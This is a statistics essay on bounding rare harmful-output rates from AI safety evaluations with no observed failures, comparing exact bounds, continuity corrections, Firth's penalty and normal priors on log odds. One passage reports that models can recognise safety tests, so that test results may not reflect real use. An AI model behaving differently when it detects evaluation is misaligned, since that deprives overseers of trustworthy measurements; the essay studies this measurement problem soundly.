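# Estimating low failure rates from evaluations with no harmful outputs: weakly informative priors compared with continuity corrections

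## What does an evaluation with no harmful outputs show?

A safety evaluation consists of running an AI system on a set of prompts or tasks and counting the harmful outputs. Developers cite the count when they decide whether to release a system and when they argue that a new version is safer than the last. For rare kinds of harm, the count is often zero. A count of zero does not show that the system never fails, because a longer test might have found a failure. It is also little help in comparing systems, since two systems that both score zero may differ tenfold in how often they fail.

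Medical researchers have long faced the same difficulty with side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. Statisticians call it a zero-numerator problem, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) defines as estimating the probability of something that could conceivably happen but hasn't yet appeared in the data. To compare two treatments, or two AI systems, on such data, analysts often use a continuity correction, which adds a small number to the counts so that the usual formulas work. An alternative from medical meta-analysis, the joint analysis of many trials, is a binomial-normal hierarchical model with a weakly informative prior. It analyzes several evaluations together and starts from a mild assumption about how far two systems could plausibly differ. How much we can learn from either method depends on how much information a run without events contains.

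### Terms

A *trial* is one scored output or episode, and an *event* is a trial that the scoring rule counts as harmful. An *evaluation* is a set of trials on one task, and it may cover one system or compare two. An *arm* is the set of trials from one system. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a trial is an event. An arm with 2 events in 1000 trials, written 2/1000, has an observed rate of 0.2%, but p remains unknown.

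Statistical methods for rare events often use odds instead of probabilities. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its *log odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A failure rate of 1% has log odds of −4.6, a rate of 0.1% has −6.9 and a rate of 0.01% has −9.2. Each tenfold cut in the rate lowers the log odds by about 2.3, and a rate of exactly zero has log odds of minus infinity. The *odds ratio* is the odds in one arm divided by the odds in the other. When events are rare, it nearly equals the ratio of the two failure rates. For example, rates of 0.2% and 0.1% give an odds ratio of 2.002. The logarithm of the odds ratio is the difference in log odds between the arms.

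A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of p is before the run. To apply Bayes's theorem, we multiply the prior by the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed data at each value of p. We then rescale the product to get the *posterior*, the distribution that describes how plausible each value is after the run.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

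Suppose a system goes through n trials, each with the same probability p of an event and each independent of the rest. One trial passes without an event with probability 1 − p, so the probability of a clean run, one with no events at all, is

(1 − p)^n.

For 1000 trials, this likelihood is 0.90 at a failure rate of 0.01%, 0.37 at 0.1%, 0.05 at 0.3% and 0.00004 at 1%. It peaks at p = 0, so the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the data most probable, is zero. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, warns against treating that estimate as proof that p is zero. A finite run can only support the claim that p is below some small threshold.

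To find the threshold, take the rate U at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − U)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. For 0/1000 it comes to 0.299%, or 0.30% after rounding. A shortcut follows from taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small U the logarithm of 1 − U is close to −U, which leaves U ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who read reports of complication rates of zero, provided the report covers more than 30 patients. In smaller samples the shortcut overshoots a little. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, computes an exact bound of 13.9% for 0/20, where 3/n would give 15%.

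The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate were 0.30% or higher, a clean run of 1000 would happen at most one time in twenty. Saying that p is below 0.30% with 95% probability requires a prior. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, gives almost the same limit, so John D. Cook's blog post *First time seeing a rare event* describes the rule as one that both frequentist and Bayesian statistics can derive. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that analysts regard as neutral, puts more weight near 0 and 1. For 0/1000, it gives an upper limit of about 0.19% and a posterior mean of 0.05%, compared with a posterior mean of 0.10% under the uniform prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts between neutral priors as a reason to put real information into the prior. It also warns that an upper bound chosen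 to be conservative can backfire as an input to later predictions or decisions.

Published bounds can be one-sided or two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which allows 2.5% for error on each side and so has an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.37% for 0/1000. The lower limit is zero whatever the number of trials. The textbook interval based on the normal curve does worse here because it shrinks to a single point when there are no events. All these formulas require the evaluator to fix n in advance. An evaluator who decides when to stop while watching the results needs what Chang calls a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough to hold at every possible stopping point at once.

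A first harmful output changes the range of plausible failure rates less than it changes the maximum likelihood estimate. If it occurs on trial N, the estimate jumps from zero to 1/N. By Cook's calculation with the Jeffreys prior, the 95% interval then runs from about 0.1/N to 4.7/N, compared with 0 to 3/N for N trials with no harmful outputs. For 1000 trials, the interval is 0.01% to 0.47% instead of 0 to 0.30%.

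### How far a clean run should move belief

An upper bound of 0.30% may be low enough when the failure is a rude reply, but too high to be useful when it is help with a biological weapon. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out when a bound is low enough for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. The main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. A score of 0/520 gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. But a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1000 would pass all 520 trials 59% of the time. Reducing the chance of such a false pass below 5% takes about 3,000 trials, more than any of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit contains. If the true rate is 1 in 100, it takes 299.

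Kaur then asks how much a clean run should change an evaluator's mind. If one hypothesis puts the failure rate at p and another puts it at p/2, the odds of the first against the second after the run equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. The table gives the factor by which a clean run of 520 trials cuts these odds. It also gives the number of clean trials that would cut them tenfold.

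| Higher failure rate, p | Chance that 520 trials are clean | Cut in the odds after 0/520 | Trials for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 times | 458 |
| 1 in 1000 | 59.4% | 1.3 times | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 1.03 times | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 times | 460,514 |

The evidence weakens as the rate falls because a clean run becomes nearly certain under both hypotheses. This happens even if the alternative is a system that never fails, rather than one with half the failure rate. Against that alternative, a result of 0/520 cuts the odds on a 1-in-1000 rate by a factor of only 1.7.

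The weakness of clean results as evidence about rare failures matters more when those failures are serious. If releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator begins with even odds, Kaur's rule requires the odds that the system is unsafe to fall a hundredfold before release. That takes 915 clean trials at a rate of 1 in 100 and about 92,000 at 1 in 10,000. These calculations use assumed rates because few have been measured, and the evaluator must still supply the prior odds. But they show that the same clean result can be strong evidence about a common failure and almost none about a rare one. Even one event in 520 trials favours the safer hypothesis over a rate of 1 in 100, by a factor of about 7, because the higher rate predicts about five events.

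### Independent trials

The likelihood multiplies the same factor n times, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Evaluators often break this condition by running each task many times or by writing hundreds of prompts from a few templates. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with each task's success probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The mean success rate was 0.4825 whether they kept the tasks separate or treated the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks. Keeping the tasks separate gave a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that mean, of 0.07329. Treating the attempts as separate tasks gave 0.02502, which is too small by a factor of 2.93. Repeating tasks reduces only the error from chance variation between attempts, so an evaluator has to add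 tasks to reduce the error from differences between them.

The figure of 2.93 comes from a simulation with success rates spread over the whole range, and it will not carry over to rare failures. The error will still be in the same direction, and it can be severe. Suppose one task in a hundred always triggers a failure and the other ninety-nine never do, so the average failure rate is 1%. An evaluator who draws 20 tasks and runs each 50 times has an 82% chance of seeing no failures in 1000 trials. If the trials were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

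As a first approximation, Kaur divides the number of trials, n, by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 trials provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. If none of the 1,000 trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1% instead of 0.30%. Kaur prefers a model that lets the failure rate vary from cluster to cluster.

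What an evaluation shows depends on what the evaluator counts as a trial. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert as a single trial if the expert adapts each probe to the last reply. Kaur also cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. The card therefore supports an estimate of the failure rate per prompt but not per response, although users receive individual responses.

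### Judges that miss events

A human or a language model has to apply the scoring rule, and a judge that misses events produces zeros of its own. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) writes the relation as

flagged rate = f + (s − f) × p,

where s is the share of events that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If there are no false alarms, the flagged rate is s × p. A run with no flags bounds that product at about 3/n, so the bound on the failure rate itself is about 3/(ns). A judge that catches half of all events doubles the bound for 0/1000 to 0.6%, and one that catches a fifth raises it to 1.5%.

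Evidence from deployed and experimental judges suggests that s can be very low. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a related set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug 125 times, but the developers had set the gate to fail only on crashes and hard-coded checks. The defects were mostly order errors in one company's product, so the case does not provide a general estimate of s. The standard correction for judge error, which solves the equation above for p, does not help here, because when the flagged rate is zero it gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate. An evaluator can still put an upper bound on p, but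 only if they know that s is well above zero.

The value of s depends on what the judge sees. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested judges by planting one known error in each of a set of correct runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work in electronic health records. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check. Language-model judges that saw only the agent's final answer could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. They flagged faulty and correct runs equally often, and flagged more than half of the correct ones. Judges that also saw the agent's actions and the record system's replies flagged the faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than their correct counterparts.

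Planting errors also gives evaluators enough events to measure how often a judge catches them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a calibration set labelled by humans. If events are as rare as a clean run suggests, a calibration set sampled from ordinary outputs will contain almost none.

### Test inputs unlike those in use

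The failure rate in the formula is the rate on the inputs that the evaluator sampled. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all failures lie in a region of inputs that the test almost never samples and users enter nearly all the time. A test of any length could then find no failures even if the failure rate in use were near 100%. Without an assumption that links test inputs to real ones, a clean test places no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment. Nazeri and colleagues give a smaller example of how results depend on test conditions. They sampled one model repeatedly on one prompt and saw no harmful outputs at a temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) of 0.7, but four at 1.0.

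In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared safety test results with real traffic at OpenAI. The tests used prompts that had provoked misbehaviour from earlier models, which is a common approach. The comparison covered 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of disallowed content in real use changed by at least half between one GPT-5-series release and the next. The test scores moved in the right direction in 7 of the 13, about what chance would give. Replaying the openings of real conversations with the new model got the direction right in 12. Conventional tests may predict poorly partly because models can recognise them. A detector built on GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of that model's test transcripts as evaluations, but only 5.4% of its real conversations.

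Even with representative inputs, n limits how low a failure rate an evaluation can detect. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula, such a simulation would contain no failures 90% of the time. Methods that steer sampling towards failures and then correct for the steering can estimate lower rates than counting failures in ordinary samples can.

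No prior on the log odds can correct for a violation of these conditions, because Bayes's theorem takes the likelihood as given. An analyst who enters 1000 trials when there were 20 tasks, or counts flags when the question is about events, will get a precise posterior for the wrong quantity.

### Two arms with few or no events

Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes more data than putting an upper bound on one system's rate. Kaur estimates that detecting a halving of a 1% failure rate with 80% probability takes about 3,700 trials in each arm. Most comparisons have far fewer, and many have an arm with no events. A two-arm evaluation with no events in exactly one arm is a *single-zero evaluation*, and one with no events in either arm is a *double-zero evaluation*.

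OpenAI's data include a real double zero, in which GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both produced no unsafe outputs on the test prompts about extremism. In actual use, Williams and colleagues found 0.1 such outputs per 100,000 turns for GPT-5 and 2.0 for GPT-5.1. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, so the GPT-5 figure can reflect at most one or two unsafe turns, and the twentyfold ratio is uncertain. Still, both rates are far too low for a test of ordinary size to distinguish from zero, and the equal test scores did not predict the increase in use.

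The following invented figures compare an old system with a possible replacement on three evaluations with the same number of trials in each arm.

| Evaluation | Old system | New system | Type | 95% upper bound, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6/500 | 0/500 | single-zero | 0.60% |
| B | 1/300 | 0/300 | single-zero | 0.99% |
| C | 0/1000 | 0/1000 | double-zero | 0.30% |

The bounds in the last column are a poor tool for choosing between the systems. In evaluation B the new system had fewer events than the old one, yet its upper bound of 0.99% is three times the old system's observed rate of 0.33%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that an analyst who applies the rule of three to the arm with no events and an ordinary estimate to the other is comparing a pessimistic figure with a neutral one. A better first step is to consider how likely the observed split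 would be if the two systems had the same failure rate. The single event in B would be equally likely to fall in either arm. All six events in A would fall in the old system's arm only about one time in 65.

The odds ratio should express that difference in strength, but it cannot when computed directly from the counts. Dividing the new system's odds by the old system's gives zero for both A and B, so the log odds ratio is minus infinity in both cases. For C, it gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

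## Why do maximum likelihood and continuity corrections fail at zero?

The log odds ratio of minus infinity in evaluations A and B is also the maximum likelihood estimate, so fitting a more elaborate model to the same counts does not make it finite. Continuity corrections make it finite by adding events that did not happen, but the result depends heavily on how many the analyst adds.

### Maximum likelihood in a single arm

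For an arm with r events in n trials, the maximum likelihood estimate of the failure rate is p̂ = r/n, and its usual standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). When r is zero, both are zero. The textbook 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, therefore shrinks to a point, whether n is 10 or 10,000.

On the log odds scale, the same data give an estimate of minus infinity. If η is the log odds, the log-likelihood of a clean run is −n log(1 + e^η), which keeps rising as η falls and so has no peak. The standard error on this scale is 1/√(np(1 − p)). For 1000 trials, it is about 1 at log odds of −6.9, 3 at −9.2 and 10 at −11.5, and it grows without limit. The standard error is therefore zero on the probability scale and infinite on the log odds scale. Maximum likelihood fails here because it summarises the likelihood by a peak and a standard error, and this likelihood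 has no peak. The likelihood itself is sound, since the exact upper bound of 0.30% comes from it.

Zero-width intervals reduce *coverage*, the share of repeated runs in which an interval contains the true value. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1000 and each run has 1000 trials. About 37% of runs produce no failures and give an interval from 0 to 0, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, coverage falls below 10%.

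Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation in large samples, contain the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated the experiment five times. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller datasets did worse. The shortfall at 100 questions looks mild because few of the simulated rates were near 0 or 1, where the approximation is worst. On real results from a 20-question test of tool use, some intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

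The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, has the same weakness, because resampling 1000 zeros produces only zeros. For a single system, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, which remains reasonable when the observed rate is at or near 0% or 100%. For 0/1000, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.38%, close to the exact two-sided limit of 0.37%.

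To compare two systems, Bowyer and colleagues computed the odds ratio from random draws from each system's posterior. The resulting intervals had good coverage at every sample size tested. This test favoured the method because the simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution as the method's prior. When they simulated rates from other distributions, coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal approximation.

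### Separation

An analyst could try to improve the comparison by fitting evaluations A, B and C together, usually with logistic regression, which models the log odds of an event as a sum of terms. Here the model would have one term for each evaluation's baseline and one for the new system. The new system's term is the log odds ratio, which is assumed to be the same in all three evaluations.

All seven events in the example come from the old system. If the two systems had equal failure rates, the probability of that split would be about 0.008. It rises to 0.51 if the odds ratio is 0.1 and to 0.93 if it is 0.01. The probability keeps rising as the odds ratio approaches zero, so the estimated log odds ratio is again minus infinity. Adding evaluations does not make the estimate finite if the new system has no events in any of them.

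Statisticians call data *separated* when some combination of the explanatory variables perfectly predicts the outcome for at least part of the sample. In the example, knowing that a trial comes from the new system is enough to predict that it has no event. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) cites a 1984 proof that a logistic regression has an infinite maximum likelihood estimate exactly when the data are separated.

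Software often hides the problem, because a fitting program stops when further steps hardly improve the likelihood and prints whatever value it has reached. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a model of team strength to 262 basketball games, in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs and the San Antonio Spurs had won 13 of 17. The standard function in R, a statistical programming language, estimated the 76ers' strength relative to the Spurs at −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. By the usual significance test, which divides the estimate by its standard error, there is no evidence of a difference between the two teams, despite their records.

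Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, found the same pattern in a survey of trips to a Texas lake, where everyone who had paid the annual fee had visited. The fitted coefficient for paying was 15.98, which multiplies the odds of a visit by almost nine million, but its standard error was 602.91 and its p-value 0.98. Rusch and colleagues warn that an analyst may drop such a variable, thinking it unimportant. An analyst comparing the safety of two systems would make the same mistake by reporting no difference between them because one never failed.

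As with a single clean run, the seven events give an upper limit on the odds ratio but no lower one. If the odds ratio were 0.69 or higher, there would be at most a 2.5% chance that all seven fell in the old system's arms.

### Half an event in every cell

The standard continuity correction adds 0.5 to each cell of a two-by-two table, which holds the events and non-events in each arm. An arm with 0 events in 500 then has 0.5 events and 500.5 non-events, so its log odds are −6.91. The standard error of the resulting log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four corrected cells.

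The choice of 0.5 comes from a large-sample argument. As *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* explains, log odds computed from raw counts are too low on average when the failure rate is below one half. For n trials with failure rate p, the leading term in that error is (1 − 2p)/(2np(1 − p)), and adding 0.5 to both the events and the non-events cancels it. For rare events, the term is close to 1 divided by twice the expected number of events, so it is 0.01 with 50 expected events and 1 with half an expected event. With so few expected events, the approximation behind the formula no longer holds, so the argument for 0.5 is weakest where analysts most need a correction. The argument also assumes independent trials. If trials within an arm are correlated and the two arms' failure rates differ, the bias remains however large the arms are, and adding 0.5 does not remove it.

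The correction can also create a spurious difference between systems tested on different numbers of trials. Suppose an old system has 0 failures in 1000 trials and a new one has 0 in 100. Adding 0.5 to each cell gives odds of failure of 0.5/1000.5 for the old system and 0.5/100.5 for the new one. The odds ratio is about 10, so the new system appears about ten times as likely to fail, even though neither system has failed.

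Sweeting, Sutton and Lambert proposed two alternatives in *What to add to nothing?* (2004). One adds to each arm a correction equal to that arm's share of all the trials. StatsDirect's *Meta-analysis Options*, a software manual, gives these amounts as 1/(R + 1) for the treatment group and R/(R + 1) for the control group, where R is the control group's size divided by the treatment group's. In the example with 1000 and 100 trials, the correction is 0.91 for the old system and 0.09 for the new one, and the odds ratio returns to 1.

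Their other alternative, the empirical correction, uses the pooled odds ratio from the evaluations that have events in both arms. If that ratio is 0.5 and the arms are equal in size, the correction adds one third of an event to the new system's arm and two thirds to the old one's. An evaluation with no events then has a corrected odds ratio of about 0.5 as well. This copies the result of the informative evaluations into the empty ones, which then count as additional support for that result. The correction also cannot be calculated when every evaluation has an arm with no events. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* reports this problem in trials of heparin to prevent non-fatal pulmonary embolism, and it also rules out the empirical correction for A, B and C.

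In simulations, Sweeting, Sutton and Lambert found that adding 0.5 to every cell could produce severe bias, especially when the arms differed greatly in size, and that the varying corrections did better. Corrections also do well in some later simulations, whose conditions matter for judging the alternatives.

### Corrections in medical reviews

Most medical reviewers use a correction anyway. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses*, examined 640 systematic reviews of adverse events from 2008–2011 and 2015–2020. At least 406 included a study with no events in one or both arms. Of the 305 reviews from 2015–2020 with single-zero studies (no events in one arm), 263 used the continuity correction or a variant. Of the 223 reviews from both periods with double-zero studies (no events in either arm), 170 left those studies out,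 and 148 of those did not discuss how that might affect the result. Only 131 of the 406 reviews reported how they handled arms with no events, and 53 checked their results with a second method.

Researchers use continuity corrections partly because software applies them by default. RevMan, Cochrane's program for systematic reviews of medical evidence, automatically adds 0.5 even for the Mantel–Haenszel method, which can usually handle some arms with no events because it combines counts across studies before taking a ratio. In *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews*, Ades, Caldwell and colleagues (2025) cite a reanalysis of 885 Cochrane meta-analyses in which the odds ratio was off by 25% or more in about 30% of cases. They give the example of a 2014 review of antibiotics given during labour to prevent a dangerous infection in newborns, where the correction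 made the antibiotics look only about half as effective as the uncorrected estimate did. Tsujimoto, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2025), who did the reanalysis, confirm in *Authors’ reply* that RevMan still offers no Mantel–Haenszel analysis without the correction.

Removing the correction would not help with the AI example. For each evaluation, the Mantel–Haenszel numerator multiplies the new system's events by the old system's non-events. The new system has no events in any evaluation, so the pooled odds ratio is zero again.

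### The corrected analysis of A, B and C

Adding 0.5 to every cell gives the following results. The pooled row uses *inverse-variance* weights, which are 1 divided by each evaluation's squared standard error.

| Evaluation | Corrected events, old and new | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 and 0.5 | −2.58 | 1.47 | 0.076 (0.004 to 1.35) | 43% |
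| B | 1.5 and 0.5 | −1.10 | 1.64 | 0.33 (0.013 to 8.2) | 34% |
| C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 1 (0.02 to 50) | 23% |
| Pooled | | −1.48 | 0.96 | 0.23 (0.035 to 1.5) | 100% |

The pooled interval includes 1, so an analyst relying on it would report that the systems may well be equally safe. An interval based on the split of the seven events supports a stronger conclusion, since its upper limit is 0.69. Much of the difference comes from the half event added to each of the new system's arms, which adds 1/0.5 = 2 to the squared standard error for that evaluation. In a single evaluation with large arms of equal size and no events for the new system, the corrected interval excludes 1 only if the old system has at least nine events. Yet the split of six to none in A is already unlikely if the systems fail equally often.

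Including evaluation C also moves the result towards no difference. Without it, the pooled odds ratio would be 0.15, with an interval from 0.017 to 1.25. C gets nearly a quarter of the weight because its standard error is about 2 however many trials it has. With 10 trials in each arm instead of 1000, its share would still be 22%. If the evaluator split the same outputs from C into ten evaluations of 100 trials per arm, the pooled odds ratio would rise from 0.23 to 0.62. Many reviewers avoid this problem by dropping double-zero studies, which has its own drawbacks.

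The size of the correction matters as much. With 0.1 in each cell, the pooled odds ratio is 0.074 and the interval runs from 0.0013 to 4.0. With 1 in each cell, the odds ratio is 0.34 and the interval runs from 0.087 to 1.4. Larger corrections narrow the interval because the formula treats the added events as data. The correction based on arm sizes does not solve this problem, since it equals 0.5 whenever the arms are equal.

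### The correction as a prior

The figure of 0.5 also arises from a general remedy for separation that David Firth published in 1993. Firth's method adds a penalty to the log-likelihood, equal to half the logarithm of the statistical information (for a model with several terms, of the determinant of the information matrix). In a single arm, the information about the log odds is np(1 − p). Leaving out constants, the penalised log-likelihood is therefore

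(r + ½) log p + (n − r + ½) log(1 − p).

This is the log-likelihood of the data with half an event and half a non-event added. It peaks at p = (r + ½)/(n + 1), which for 0/1000 is 0.05%, or log odds of −7.60. The 0.5 correction gives exactly the same value.

The penalty is the logarithm of the Jeffreys prior, up to a constant, so the penalised log-likelihood is the logarithm of a posterior density. The corrected log odds are therefore the mode (highest point) of the log-odds posterior under that prior. But on the scale of p, the posterior for a clean run is highest at zero, because changing the scale changes the shape of a density. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021) note in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* that, for a two-arm table, Firth's method amounts to adding 0.5 to each of the four cells. An analyst who corrects the counts has therefore already used a prior, usually without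 stating or defending it.

This prior peaks at a failure rate of 50% on the log odds scale. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the penalty always gives finite estimates and causes *shrinkage*, a pull towards the centre of the prior, here a 50% chance of an event. Puhr and colleagues illustrate the resulting bias with 5 events among 100 people in one group and 1 among 5 in another. The average predicted risk is 5.71% under maximum likelihood and 6.38% under Firth's method, an overestimate of 11.6%. Their two proposed modifications bring the average prediction back to the observed rate, which does not help when an evaluation has no harmful outputs, because the observed rate is then zero.

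Finite estimates do not guarantee reliable intervals either. For 0/1000, the corrected log odds and their standard error of 1.41 give a 95% interval from 0.003% to 0.79%. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 (0.001%), this interval lies entirely above it. Runs that contain an event give even higher intervals, so every possible run of 1000 trials would miss the true rate. Kosmidis and Firth show more generally that if a method can return only finitely many estimates, all of them finite, its intervals must miss sufficiently extreme true values.

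The prior behind the correction is also applied once per evaluation. A, B and C contain seven real events, and correcting them adds three more. Splitting C into ten parts raises the number added to twelve, which is why the pooled odds ratio moved so far. Dividing the same trials among more files should not strengthen an assumption about how far two systems differ. *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (Günhan, Röver and Friede, 2018) also describes its weakly informative prior as a form of penalisation, but places it on the treatment effect that the studies share and leaves the counts unchanged.

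Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) have already used Firth's method in an AI evaluation. In *Please Reach Out*, they tested how often eight language models refer users to professional help after the users disclose symptoms of depression or anxiety. The 840 prompts covered 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, with five phrasings of each, and the prompts at the lowest level described no symptom. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted a referral from the severity and the symptom. The data were separated whenever a model made no referrals at the lowest level, so they used Firth's penalty. They also based their intervals and tests on the penalised likelihood instead of dividing estimates by standard errors.

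For referrals of any kind, all eight models responded significantly to the step from no symptom to a mild one. With ordinary maximum likelihood and the usual test, that step could have looked insignificant for a model that never referred users without symptoms, as the basketball team's losing streak did. The penalty suits this study better than it would suit a test for rare harm. By Puhr and colleagues' formula, it adds half an event per parameter, so with 45 parameters in each regression it added 22.5 referrals to 840 responses. That matters little when a model refers users in a large share of its replies. But if a failure occurs once in 1000 prompts, 840 prompts would produce about one real event, and the penalty would add more than twenty times as many.

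## What does a prior on the log odds do to a single zero-event run?

The 0.5 correction implicitly assumes a prior. An analyst can instead state one explicitly, as a normal distribution on the log odds with centre m and standard deviation s. Here m is the value the analyst finds most plausible before the run, and s expresses how far the true value might be from m. After a run with no harmful outputs, the result depends heavily on both m and s, because the run rules out high failure rates but does not distinguish between very low ones.

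### The posterior mode

Let η be the log odds and p the matching failure rate. Leaving out constants, the logarithm of the posterior after n clean trials is

−n log(1 + e^η) − (η − m)²/(2s²).

The first term is the log-likelihood, which keeps rising as η falls. The second comes from the prior and drops ever more steeply as η moves away from m, so the sum has a peak. To find it, differentiate with respect to η. The first term gives −np, because e^η/(1 + e^η) is p, and the second gives (m − η)/s². Setting their sum to zero yields

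n·p = (m − η)/s².

The left side is the number of events expected in n trials at a failure rate of p. The right side is how far the estimate lies below the centre of the prior, divided by the prior's variance. If the prior is narrow, the two sides are equal at a rate where we would expect several events, even though none occurred.

Setting m = 0 centres the prior on a failure rate of 50%. For a run with 0/1000 failures, we can then solve the equation by trial and error. With s = 1, the estimated log odds are −5.25 and the failure rate is 0.52%. With s = 2.82, the width that Günhan and colleagues use for the difference between two treatments, they are −7.03 and 0.09%. With s = 10, they are −9.28 and 0.009%. Increasing s from 1 to 10 therefore lowers the estimated failure rate almost sixtyfold for the same run.

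The posterior mode for s = 1 is higher than the exact 95% upper bound of 0.30%. If the failure rate were 0.52%, we would expect five events in 1000 trials and see none only about once in 190 runs. At the exact bound we would expect about three events, so the mode exceeds the bound whenever (m − η)/s² is more than 3. With m = 0 and s = 1, that happens for every clean run longer than about 60 trials. Further clean trials lower the mode, but the bound falls faster. After 10,000 clean trials the mode is 0.072% and the bound is 0.030%, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.75 to 2.4.

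The problem comes from combining a narrow prior with a centre of 50%. If we keep s = 1 but move the centre to a failure rate of 0.1%, the mode for 0/1000 falls to 0.057%. But that prior puts 95% of its probability between about 0.014% and 0.7%, which is a strong claim that the analyst would need evidence for.

### 0/1000 under different priors

The posterior is skewed, and the mode is only one point on it, so the table adds the posterior median and 95th percentile, both computed by numerical integration. All three normal priors are centred at 0. The second column gives the probability of a clean run of 1000 under each prior.

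| Prior or method | Prior chance of 0/1000 | Failure rate at the mode of the log odds | Posterior median | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, s = 1 | 2 in a billion | 0.52% | 0.50% | 0.92% |
| Normal, s = 2.82 | 0.7% | 0.09% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Normal, s = 10 | 23% | 0.009% | 0.0006% | 0.07% |
| Uniform on p | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys | 1.8% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.19% |
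| 0.5 correction | none stated | 0.05% | none | 0.51% |
| Maximum likelihood and exact bound | none | 0 | none | 0.30% |

The limit for the 0.5 correction is one-sided, to match the others, and uses the normal approximation.

After a clean run, widening a prior centred at 50% makes the estimate less cautious, even though analysts often widen priors to be more cautious. This is because most of the range the wider prior adds is at rates too low for the run to test. Increasing s from 1 to 10 lowers the posterior median from 1 in 200 to about 6 in a million. An infinitely wide normal prior, which is flat on the log odds scale, gives no usable posterior, because the probability moves towards log odds of minus infinity as the prior widens.

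The wide prior's upper limit is risky too. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, about 37% of runs of 1000 will be clean, and after every one of them the prior with s = 10 gives an upper limit of 0.07%, below the true rate. The exact bound has at least a 95% chance of covering the true rate, whatever that rate is, while a Bayesian limit has a 95% chance only on average over rates drawn from the prior, so its reliability depends on the prior.

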